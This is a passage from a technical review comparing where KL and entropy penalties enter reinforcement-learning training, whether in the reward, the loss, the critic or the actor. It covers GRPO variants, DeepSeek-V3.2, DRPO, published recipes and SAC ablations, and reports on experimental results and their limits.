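Zhang and colleagues correct GRPO by multiplying k3 by w and differentiating the product. This gives the exact reverse-KL gradient when the samples are fresh, as shown earlier, and also when they are stale, because the coefficient on the score function becomes w·log(π/π_ref). With this correction, the old policy's samples in the example give 0.198.

Liu and colleagues instead take each loss's equivalent reward-side coefficient, derived earlier, and treat it like an advantage, with a ratio and a clip. For k2 this again gives the reverse-KL gradient, but for k3 it gives the forward-KL gradient, which is 0.400 in the example. The two methods therefore give the same GRPO penalty different optima. A developer who multiplies k3 by w but puts a stop-gradient on the ratio corrects for stale samples but accidentally keeps the forward-KL gradient.

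Liu and colleagues offer two ways to apply the clip. They prefer to combine the task reward and the penalty coefficient into one advantage and clip once. The alternative clips the two terms separately, which allows a wider range for the reward. As printed, the alternative subtracts a clipped minimum, which reverses the effect of the clip. If a response is already too common and w passes 1 + ε, the penalty stops acting when it should be making the response less likely. Putting the minus sign inside the minimum restores PPO's usual behaviour.

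### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek, which developed GRPO, later changed its penalty. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO with k3 in the loss, no ratio on the penalty, and advantages divided by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by π/π_old, the same correction Zhang and colleagues use, and computes advantages by subtracting only the group mean. According to Vojnovic and Yun, for a single action, these two changes bring GRPO's optimum close to that of standard RLHF.

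DeepSeek added the ratio because plain k3 gives huge weights to tokens that have become rare. These weights make the updates noisy, which gradually degrades the model's output. For example, if a token's probability was 10% under the reference and 1% under the old policy, and is now 0.1%, its coefficient is −99 with plain k3 and −0.46 with the ratio.

The corrected gradient, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes as unbiased, is unbiased only for one token's divergence after a given prefix, because the old policy also generated the prefix. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens up to that point. GRPO and PPO use only the current token's ratio, which is much less noisy but leaves some bias. The per-token penalty also omits each token's effect on later drift.

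The corrected penalty uses the ratio without clipping it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also discards the policy-gradient term for responses with negative advantages when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. The formula drops only that term, so the KL penalty still applies to those responses.

### Penalties towards the old policy

Stale samples are also the reason to penalize distance from the old policy. This penalty does not work in the reward if the code computes it only once per batch, because the current and old policies are still identical at that point and log(π/π_old) is zero for every token. The penalty must either go in the loss or be recomputed at each step, as Zhang and colleagues do.

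PPO's clip limits the same distance through the ratio. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, argue that the ratio is a poor measure for language models. A token whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100, although the shift is only a tenth of a percentage point. A token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81, which a clip with ε = 0.2 still allows. An earlier method, DPPO, therefore limits the absolute change in probability and drops a token's gradient when an update would take it further past the limit. Yao and colleagues replace this hard cutoff with a smooth penalty and call the method Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). It maximizes, for each token,

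```
w·A − |A|/(2δ) · π_old·(w − 1)²
```

When an update moves a token's probability away from its old value, the penalty multiplies the token's ordinary policy gradient by 1 − |π − π_old|/δ. The gradient shrinks to zero as the shift reaches δ and reverses beyond that. When the update moves the probability back toward its old value, the multiplier is 1 + |π − π_old|/δ.

The factor |A| keeps the point where reward and penalty balance at a shift of δ, whatever the scale of the advantages. Without it, they would balance at a shift of δ·A, so dividing the advantages by a small standard deviation would let the policy move further. DRPO's penalty is in the loss, but this factor makes it scale with the reward, as a reward-side penalty does. The penalty also vanishes when every advantage in a group is zero. With the factor included, the penalty is no longer a pure divergence between two policies.

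Yao and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters on mathematics problems in six settings, some with reduced numerical precision. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six. Without a trust region, accuracy fell in three of them, in one case from 25% to 17% with a 4-billion-parameter model.

DRPO also did better in every setting than a forward-KL penalty towards the old policy with no advantage weight. The sampled form of that penalty pushes up the log-probability of every sampled token equally. When a token has a positive advantage, the penalty therefore adds to the increase in its probability, and it restrains the policy only through its effect on other tokens. Weighting the KL by |A| improved results, but DRPO still did better. The researchers tuned the weighted penalty in only one of the six settings, so more tuning might narrow the gap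 in the other five.

The reported threshold makes these results harder to interpret. The main experiments set δ to 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so under the printed formula the multiplier stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and the gradient never reverses. Yet the paper attributes most of the gain to correcting tokens outside the trust region. Either the code scales δ differently from the formula, or a change of at most 8% in each token's weight produced the improvement.

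## What do controlled training runs and published recipes show?

Training runs on language models mostly agree with the derivations. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both train stably in most set-ups, and k1 in the reward often scores higher at the same β. k1 in the loss does not restrain the policy, and k3 in the reward makes training collapse. The main exception is GRPO, where subtracting the penalty from the reward before group normalization has also caused collapse. Many recent recipes drop the reference penalty, which removes the choice between reward and loss.

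### Four combinations on one task

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They used RLOO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Every update used fresh samples, with five responses per problem of up to 1,024 tokens each. They tested k1 and k3 both in the reward and in the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

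With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed fully or partly at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more robust, failing at β = 1 but training normally at 0.05, where it did about as well as with no penalty. The paper's text and figure caption give conflicting results for Qwen at 0.1. A useless penalty adds noise in proportion to β, so it is odd that Llama was stable at 0.1 but not at 0.05. Some of these outcomes were probably due to chance.

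The other two combinations were stable, and both scored higher with a smaller β. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the reward scored an average of 6.21% higher on two mathematics tests than Qwen with k3 in the loss, and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gains were 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in science. These are relative improvements, so a gain of 6.21% would raise a score of 60% to 63.7%. The researchers emphasize the benefit outside the training subject, but only Qwen gained more there than in mathematics.

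In a smaller experiment, with β = 0.1 and 150 steps, the researchers also put each formula in both the reward and the loss, which restores the exact gradient for k1 and k3. Both of these runs beat k3 in the loss alone, as did k1 in the reward alone. The best run in mathematics was k1 in the reward, and the best in science was k3 in both places. Because k3 did badly in the reward alone, moderately well in the loss alone and well in both, the results suggest that the problem was the missing part of the gradient rather than the formula.

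The ranking of the combinations was similar in a test on code, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to predict a program's output from its input or its input from its output. k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward tended to hurt performance at β = 0.1, and the run with no penalty did best.

Shah and colleagues then tested asynchronous training, in which some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the samples are always somewhat stale. They trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, using Dr. GRPO with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test. None of the four combinations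 gives the exact gradient of the sequence KL on stale samples, so exactness alone cannot explain the differences between them.

### The same β can mean different restraint

Tang and Munos trained a very similar model on the same problems and found little difference between the exact reverse-KL gradient and k3 in the loss. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the 7,500 MATH training problems, and four samples for each gradient estimate. They plotted training reward against the sequence KL between the policy and the reference, rather than comparing scores at a fixed β. At β = 0.001, the curves for the exact gradient and k3 were similar, while k1 in the loss needed the most divergence for the same reward.

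This seems to conflict with the 15.94% gain for Llama. One explanation is that β was at least 50 times smaller than in Shah and colleagues' on-policy runs. Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the KL did not matter.

The method of comparison may also matter. If two penalties differ only in strength, a plot of reward against KL puts them on the same curve, with the weaker one at higher KL. A comparison at equal β makes the weaker one look better whenever less restraint means higher scores, as it did in both stable configurations on MATH. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen had a lower forward KL from the reference with k3 in the loss, and lower entropy with k1 in the reward. Both findings are consistent with the k3 loss restraining the policy more at the same β, but the direction of the KL could also produce them. The researchers say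 these measurements do not directly explain the performance gap. Their on-policy runs did not include a β between 0 and 0.05, so a k3 loss with a smaller coefficient might have performed as well.

In a clearer example, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems, with fresh samples and eight responses per problem. All the penalties were in the loss, with β = 0.5. The table gives average scores on mathematics tests and on three tests of general reasoning.

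| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, training with k1 in the loss went much like training with no penalty. The smaller model's training curves were nearly indistinguishable with and without it. Late in training, the larger model suddenly drifted further from the reference with k1 than without it, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the noise k1 adds.

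k2 kept both models closer to the reference than k3 did, and its rewards varied less. k3 scored slightly higher. But at this β, either penalty removed about half of the larger model's gain in mathematics, so the scores mainly reflect which one restrained the model less. They do not show which would give the better trade-off once a developer had tuned β for each. The study also has no reward-side run, so it compares formulas within one placement.

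The gap is much larger when the two policies start far apart, as in the distillation experiment by Tang and Munos described earlier, where k3 in the loss barely reduced the sequence KL. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts at the reference policy, so in a short run with a strong penalty, the policy may never move far enough from the reference for these differences to matter.

### A penalty inside GRPO's normalization

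The experiments in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* seem to contradict the success of k1 in the reward. They used GRPO to train three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The models generated five responses to each problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Subtracting the reverse-KL penalty from the reward before group normalization made all three models collapse, and the paper reports no scores for those runs.

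FRPO, the paper's own method, subtracts the penalty after normalization, as described earlier. The table averages the published scores over six mathematics tests. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and mean@16 is the average accuracy of the 16 attempts.

| Model | Measure | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | pass@16 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
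| 1.7B | mean@16 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| 4B | pass@16 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 4B | mean@16 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| 30B | pass@16 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |
| 30B | mean@16 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 53.6 |

On the 30B model, FRPO beat the loss-side penalty on all six tests by both measures. On the 4B model, the loss-side penalty did better, mostly because of two AIME competition tests with only 30 problems each. The smallest model's average accuracy hardly differed between methods.

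Scores on single tests are noisy in these runs. When the researchers replaced k1 with k3 for reverse KL in FRPO on the smallest model, the average pass@16 barely changed, at 52.4, but the AIME 2025 score fell from 20.3 to 11.8 and the AIME 2024 score rose from 27.0 to 32.2.

FRPO's penalty is also reward-side, since it acts only through the policy gradient. This kind of penalty caused collapse when added before normalization, but gave the best results on the largest model when added afterwards.

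### Does dividing by the standard deviation cause the collapse?

The next table compares the runs that used k1 in the reward with those that collapsed.

| | Shah and colleagues, fresh samples | Shah and colleagues, asynchronous | *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
| Divides by the group's standard deviation | No | No | Yes |
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B | Three Qwen3 base models |
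| Maximum response length | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| β | 0.05 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 for FRPO |
| Result with the penalty in the reward | Stable | Stable | Collapse |

Stale samples are an unlikely cause. The GRPO runs made four updates per batch, so their samples were at most three updates old, while the asynchronous runs were stable with much older samples. Shah and colleagues also tested RLOO with four updates per batch, and k1 in the reward remained stable. Penalty strength is not an obvious cause either, since β values above and below 0.01 worked without the division. A software difference is less likely because both teams used the verl training library for these on-policy or nearly on-policy runs.

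Comparisons within *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also point to normalization as the cause. FRPO trained stably with penalties built from the same log-ratios. Another run on the 30B model put the penalty in the reward but estimated advantages with GAE, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The paper reports that this worked less well than keeping GRPO's normalization of the task reward, but does not describe the run as a collapse.

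GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn tiny penalties into large advantages, as in the earlier example of four correct answers. When responses are long, this could favor shorter ones. Suppose five correct answers have 400, 500, 600, 700 and 800 tokens, with an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token and β = 0.01. Their penalties range from 0.04 to 0.08. After GRPO's normalization, the shortest answer has an advantage of +1.41 and the longest −1.41. Under RLOO, their advantages are only +0.025 and −0.025.

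Groups with equal rewards become common as a model improves, so repeated pushes towards shorter text could ruin a model that needs long reasoning. This is a conjecture, and the published results lack the measurements needed to test it.

The division is the most likely explanation, but neither paper isolates it. The GRPO runs also used longer responses and different starting models. The estimator could also matter. The paper's formula for the failed method uses k1, but if the code used k3, training would probably collapse even without the division. A direct test would repeat the failed runs without the division, subtracting only the group mean and changing nothing else.

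### Token-level and sequence-level penalties

Zhang and Ba report a 35.6% relative improvement over GRPO on their search tasks. The improvement came from the moving reference and from replacing the sampled k3 penalty with a nearly exact forward KL. It is not evidence for the token-level penalty they recommend, because GRPO already has one.

Their only test of a sequence-level penalty is the comparison with WARP, which also differs from GRPO in the other ways noted earlier, so no ablation isolates the effect of the penalty's level. WARP scored 10.6%, against 5.9% for the model before training. PPO scored 30.3%, close to GRPO's 31.2%. If the PPO run used the usual penalty in the reward, its score would be evidence against the idea that penalizing later drift caused WARP's low score.

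The other studies also change more than one thing at once. Switching from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward changes the direction of the KL and makes each token's update include the penalties on later tokens. FRPO makes both changes and also applies the importance ratio to the penalty. To measure the effect of later tokens alone, a study would need to compare a per-token k2 loss with the return-to-go of k1, using fresh samples and the same normalized task reward. Tang and Munos compared local and sequence-level gradients, but only in distillation, without a task reward.

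### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Training | β | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | RLOO on MATH, 7B and 8B | 0.05 to 1 | k1 in the reward beats k3 in the loss; k1 in the loss is often unstable; k3 in the reward collapses |
| Shah and colleagues | RLOO on code, 4B | 0.1 | No penalty is best |
| Shah and colleagues | Dr. GRPO, asynchronous, 4B and 7B | 0.005 | k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss prevent instability |
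| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | GRPO on mathematics, 1.7B to 30B | 0.01 for FRPO | Penalty before normalization collapses; FRPO is best on the 30B model |
| Liu and colleagues | GRPO on mathematics, 1.5B and 7B | 0.5 | k1 in the loss resembles no penalty; k2 stays closer to the reference than k3 |
| Tang and Munos | Reinforcement learning on MATH, 8B | 0.001 | Exact gradient and k3 in the loss perform similarly |
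| Tang and Munos | Distillation from 70B to 8B | No task reward | Sequence-level gradient reduces the KL fastest; k3 makes little progress |
| Zhang and Ba | GRPO with search, 3B | Small and positive | Moving reference and nearly exact KL improve scores; placement not isolated |

These models are small by current standards, and most of the runs lasted a few hundred steps. The tasks are largely mathematics with automatically checked answers. Shah and colleagues averaged their final evaluations over three seeds. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports standard deviations from resampling the answers to each test, which do not measure variation between training runs. Few of the comparisons tuned β separately for each method. The evidence is therefore stronger for large failures, such as k3 in the reward, than for differences of a few points between methods that work.

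### What the training libraries offer

Most libraries let the user choose both the placement and the formula, and a mismatched pair can produce one of the harmful combinations. Shah and colleagues list the settings that give k1 in the reward:

| Library | Settings for k1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| verl | Set `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | Leave `use_kl_loss` off and set `kl_estimator` to `"k1"` |
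| SkyRL | Set `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

These settings are recommended but are not necessarily the defaults. In verl, `"kl"` means k1. A user who turns on the reward-side option but selects k3, perhaps because of its reputation as the better estimator, gets the combination that collapsed. The recommended settings also do not fix the normalization problem. They reproduce the stable runs with RLOO but may reproduce the failed ones with GRPO's full normalization.

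OpenRLHF also supports a penalty in the loss, and Liu and colleagues report that it has merged their k2 version.

An older version of Hugging Face's TRL library had a controller that adjusted β to keep the KL near a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that a later rewrite deleted it. Vojnovic and Yun gave a default β of 0.04 for GRPO in 2025. The same year, Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct, a library from the Allen Institute for AI, among the projects whose code may differentiate a KL estimate and so get the wrong gradient. Lambert reports that Open Instruct now has a fixed β of 0.05 and applies the penalty in the loss.

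A library's default is weak evidence of what a particular run used. Lambert shows an Open Instruct run that trained OLMo-2-7B, an open model, directly from its base version with GRPO and β = 0. The reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the measured KL rose and then fluctuated. He describes this pattern as healthy. According to Shah and colleagues, another library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its loss-side KL term.

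### What published recipes use

Some recipes published in 2025 and 2026 put the penalty in the loss, and others use no penalty. DAPO, an open recipe for training reasoning models, dropped the reference penalty in 2025. ProRL kept the penalty in the loss and periodically reset the reference. Liu and colleagues state that ProRL uses k2, whereas the survey cited earlier lists k3. The choice between k2 and k3 affects how much each reset loosens the penalty, as explained earlier.

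Lambert finds that the reference penalty is disappearing from recipes for agents, which use tools over many turns. GLM-5's recipe drops it to speed up learning. Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, with neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, also ended up with no penalty (β = 0).

| Recipe | Penalty towards the reference policy |
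|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | k3 in the loss |
| DAPO (2025) | None |
| ProRL (2025) | In the loss, with periodic resets |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | k3 in the loss, multiplied by π/π_old |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None |
| Kimi K2 to K3 (up to 2026) | None |
| TMax (2026) | None |

None of these recipes puts the penalty in the reward, even though that placement did best in the direct comparison. This is probably partly for convenience, since GRPO and its descendants already had the penalty in the loss. These choices are weak evidence about which placement works better, because laboratories change many parts of a recipe at once and most of these developers chose between a loss-side penalty and no penalty.

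### The case for no penalty

The argument for β = 0 begins with the fact that a program that checks mathematical answers does not become unreliable on unfamiliar text the way a learned reward model can. Lambert therefore considers checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimization and sees less need for a penalty when using them.

The penalty also requires a second model in memory and an extra calculation for every response. It can hold back learning too, because it penalises any large change in behaviour, useful or not. Shah and colleagues explain that DAPO's developers wanted to save memory and let the model explore further. The results above support the concern about learning. Qwen3 did best on code with no penalty, and both models trained by Liu and colleagues lost much of their improvement at β = 0.5, though this does not rule out a much smaller β.

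Supporters of β = 0 can also point out that reinforcement learning limits drift without an explicit penalty, because a policy that learns from its own samples tends to find solutions close to its starting point. *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper that Lambert cites, found this tendency and traced it to on-policy data. In its experiments, the KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. This limit on drift depends on fresh samples, so it may be weaker in asynchronous training.

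For agents, the main danger may be drift from the policy that generated the samples, rather than from the initial model. TMax's developers trained on conversations of more than 20 turns, with responses that could span several model updates and with different software for generation and training. They found that instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below five. Lambert, one of the developers, concludes that drift from the generating policy was the limiting problem. The recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models address it by masking the gradients of tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating policy and the one being trained. A reference penalty can limit this drift only indirectly.

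### The case for keeping one

Removing the penalty can still destabilize training. Zhang and Ba found that they needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's parameters. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, a β of only 0.005 stabilized training that otherwise failed. TMax's developers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0.

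These results do not show that the reference policy is the best anchor. In an asynchronous run, a penalty for diverging from the reference may help only because it slows the policy's change, which keeps it closer to the older policies that generated its samples. A limit on the distance from the sampling policy could do this without tying the model to its starting point. A fair test would compare the two restraints at equal stability.

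The effect also varies with the model. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, adding a loss-side penalty raised the 4B model's average accuracy by 6.2 points but lowered the 30B model's by 4.2.

ProRL's periodic resets offer a compromise for long runs. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that the penalty still helps prevent overfitting during long training. Shah and colleagues note earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

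## Should an entropy or behaviour penalty enter the critic or only the actor?

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow each action. The actor learns to choose actions with high predicted reward. A developer who adds a penalty must decide whether it enters the critic's predictions or only the actor's loss.

A penalty in the critic is a reward-side penalty. It counts as part of the reward, so an action's value includes the penalties that will follow, and the policy learns to account for them. A penalty only in the actor's loss is a loss-side penalty, which affects each decision separately and does not account for the penalties that follow. Return-to-go and local penalties on tokens differ in the same way. Some methods penalize only the critic, but most of the experiments below compare a penalty in both networks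 with one in the actor alone.

Most experiments favour leaving an entropy bonus out of the critic. The evidence is more mixed for a behaviour penalty, which keeps a policy close to the data it learns from. Adding that penalty to the critic gave modest gains in one study and almost none in another.

### Two kinds of entropy bonus

Many control methods reward randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. A3C and the original PPO add an entropy bonus to the actor's loss, so their critics predict only future task reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning methods, such as soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC), instead add the entropy of every step to the return, so their critics also predict future entropy.

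Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the first version "naive" and the second "proper". They write both with a KL penalty, which becomes an entropy bonus when the reference policy is uniform. Leaving out baselines and discounting, the gradients for step t are

```
actor only:     ∇log π(a_t)·(r_t + r_{t+1} + …)              − β·∇KL_t
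in the return:  ∇log π(a_t)·(r_t + r_{t+1} − β·KL_{t+1} + …) − β·∇KL_t
```

Here KL_t is the full divergence at step t, summed over all actions. In a game with few actions, computing this sum takes little compute, and differentiating it gives the exact gradient, which avoids the problems with k1 and k3. The two versions differ only in the later KL terms. Schulman and colleagues compare the KL to a penalty for mental effort. The naive version penalizes an action for the effort of the present decision but not for the effort it will require later.

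SAC trains its networks with two formulas:

```
critic target:    r + γ·(Q(s′, a′) − β_critic·log π(a′|s′))
actor maximizes:  Q(s, a) − β_actor·log π(a|s)
```

Q is the critic's prediction, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action sampled from the policy at s′. Standard SAC uses the same coefficient, called the temperature, for the actor and the critic. Setting β_critic to zero gives the actor-only version.

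In RLHF, PPO can combine a reference penalty that enters the critic with an entropy bonus that enters only the actor's loss.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent chooses between L and R. L ends the episode with a reward of 1. R gives 0.9 and leads to a choice among four equivalent actions, after which the episode ends with no further reward. The temperature is 0.1.

Both versions make the second choice uniform, so its entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.386. The critic's value for this choice is 0.1 × 1.386 ≈ 0.139 if it includes entropy and zero if it predicts only task reward.

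```
entropy in the critic:  Q(L) = 1,  Q(R) = 0.9 + 0.139 = 1.039
entropy in the actor:   Q(L) = 1,  Q(R) = 0.9
```

The actor chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/0.1), so it picks R 60% of the time with entropy in the critic and 27% of the time without it. Including entropy in the critic lowers the average task reward from 0.97 to 0.94, but raises the total that includes future entropy from 1.07 to 1.09.

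The gap arises because four of the five paths start with R. With entropy in the critic, the policy gives each complete path a probability proportional to exp(reward/0.1), so the odds of R are four times as high as in the actor-only version. The same factor of four applies at any temperature. R gets 2.6% instead of 0.7% at a temperature of 0.02, and approaches 80% instead of 50% at very high temperatures.

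This preference can help if the four actions are real alternatives, because the agent explores states where it has options and, on some accounts, becomes more robust. But it can also result merely from how the developer described the task. If all four actions name the same movement, merging them removes the bonus and lowers R to 27%.

A KL penalty towards the uniform policy gives a different answer from the entropy bonus. The uniform second choice has a KL of zero, so the critic values R at 0.9 and both versions choose R 27% of the time. The penalty and the bonus differ by a constant, log n for n actions, which has no effect on a single decision but matters in the critic because different actions can lead to different numbers of later choices.

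### What each version converges to

In 2019, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin set out a general theory of penalized decision problems. It separates two steps that an actor-critic method repeats. Evaluation computes the value of the current policy, and the greedy step uses those values to choose a better policy. A penalty can enter only the greedy step or both steps.

If the penalty enters both, the problem is an ordinary one with a changed reward. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the penalized value of a policy equals its ordinary value when each state's expected reward is reduced by the penalty there. Evaluation has a unique fixed point, as *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) notes, because every repetition shrinks the remaining error. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) adds that the solution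 of the full problem is optimal for the penalized return among all policies. With a KL penalty, this policy is the reward-tilted reference in each state, with Q in place of the reward:

```
π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)
```

where Q includes all later penalties.

If the penalty enters only the greedy step, a stationary policy satisfies the same formula, but Q is the policy's unpenalized value. The action distribution at each state then balances reward against the randomness of that choice alone, with later decisions taken as given. Such a policy may not maximize the penalized return, and it may not be unique.

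For example, suppose an agent can stay, for a reward of 0.02, or leave, which ends the episode with no reward. With a discount of 0.99, staying forever is worth 2. With an entropy bonus only in the actor and a temperature of 0.1, three policies satisfy the formula, which stay with probabilities of 63%, 93% and almost 100%. The middle one is unstable, and training that starts from an even split settles at 63%, where the expected return is 0.03. An agent that will probably leave soon gains little by staying now, so the bonus keeps its policy random.

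Adding entropy to the critic leaves one solution, in which the agent almost always stays. Using a KL penalty towards the uniform policy in both the actor and the critic also gives a single solution, but the agent stays only 61% of the time. Entropy in the critic therefore works here because it rewards each extra step, which happens to suit this task. These calculations do not come from a published paper.

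With n actions, both versions of the entropy bonus have the same worst-case bound: the task return at either fixed point is at most β·log n/(1 − γ) below the best possible. In the actor-only version, the formula for π implies that each decision loses at most β times the policy's entropy in value, and that entropy is at most log n. The discounted sum of these losses over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). In the stay-or-leave task the bound is 6.9, much more than the actual loss of about 2.

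Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, analyze what happens when the two coefficients differ. After K rounds of training, their bound on the shortfall in penalized return has roughly this form, leaving out constants, logarithms of K and powers of 1/(1 − γ):

```
1/K + γ^m/K + |β_actor − β_critic|·log n
```

Here m is the number of evaluation steps in each round. If the actor and critic coefficients match, the bound shrinks to zero as training continues. With an actor-only bonus, a term proportional to β_actor remains.

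This result does not show which version is better, because it compares them by entropy-augmented return, which favours the version that optimizes it. The last term also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is far too loose to predict performance.

The theory is more useful when the penalty pulls towards the previous policy. Vieillard and colleagues analyzed this case in 2020, with a KL penalty in both steps. According to *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021), each greedy step multiplies the previous policy by exp(Q/β). The policy therefore depends on the sum of all past critics, whose random errors can partly cancel. With an entropy bonus, each step starts again from the uniform policy and uses only the latest critic. This fits the remark in *Geometric Value Iteration* that entropy brought no advantage in Vieillard and colleagues' error analysis.

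Whether the penalty enters the critic or only the actor does not change the endpoint here, as with the earlier penalties towards the old policy. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) describes one such algorithm, mirror descent, in which each update maximizes the reward minus a divergence from the previous iterate.

### Entropy rewards that change the length of episodes

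An entropy bonus in the critic adds reward at every step until the episode ends. If the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, the bonus can change what the agent learns to do.

Schulman and colleagues saw this when they modified DQN, a standard method for Atari video games, at a temperature of 0.1. An entropy bonus did slightly better than standard DQN, while a KL penalty towards the uniform policy did worse. The two differ only by a constant per step, which is 0.18 in a game with six actions and adds up to about 18 for an agent that never finishes, at a discount of 0.99. They suspected that the small gain came from this constant rather than greater randomness, but they ran each variant only twice per game.

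*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this effect reward inflation and tests two remedies. SACLite removes entropy from the critic and keeps it in the actor. SACZero keeps it in both but subtracts a running average from the critic's entropy bonus, so a typical step gets no extra reward.

Their simplest test is a chain of five positions. The agent loses 0.05 on every step until it reaches the last position, which ends the episode. Only a tenth of the action range moves it toward that position. A fully random policy has an entropy of about 0.7, so at a temperature of 0.2 it earns a bonus of 0.14 per step. The net reward is +0.09 per step, so the agent does better by never finishing.

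With a fixed temperature, SAC made hardly any progress on this task, while SACLite and SACZero both learned it. SAC succeeded when it could lower the temperature during training, but it needed more experience. In a version where reaching the last position did not end the episode, all three did equally well.

The same thing happened in a more realistic simulation. A two-legged robot earns up to 300 for walking to a distant goal and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the episode. Under SAC, the robot learned to do the splits and stay there, so that it didn't fall and could collect the entropy bonus until the 1,600-step limit. The bonus faded after about 1.2 million steps of training, but the robot was still doing this at 2 million. Under SACLite and SACZero, the robot soon stopped doing it.

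The opposite distortion can also occur, because entropy can be negative for continuous actions. A uniform distribution over a range of width 0.5, for example, has an entropy of log 0.5, or about −0.69. Including this entropy in the critic adds a negative term to the reward at every step, so the agent gains by ending the episode early.

### What the ablations found for entropy

Early comparisons found little difference between adding entropy to the critic and adding it only to the actor. Schulman and colleagues tested both versions with A2C on Atari games for 320 million frames at a temperature of 0.01. Including entropy in the return, and therefore in the critic, did as well as the actor-only bonus or possibly better, although they had tuned the other settings for the actor-only version. Vieillard and colleagues compared the two options on two tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, entropy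 in the critic gave no significant benefit on the Atari game Asterix and helped only at certain settings on CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

Yu and colleagues then ran a much broader comparison on simulated robots, with nine random seeds per method.

| Tasks | SAC compared with SACLite |
|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | Much worse at pushing a box and at picking and placing one |
| Four walking and running tasks | About the same |
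| Eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite | Much worse on three, about the same on five |
| Six navigation tasks with safety limits | Slower on four; struggled with both success and safety on the two pushing tasks |

Episode length cannot explain the failures on the robot arm, because those tasks have no natural end and value learning continues past the time limit. The researchers offer two other explanations. One is that the average entropy reward changes as SAC adjusts its temperature, so the critic has to learn a moving target. The other is that the entropy bonus changes the relative value of actions and can hide the task reward.

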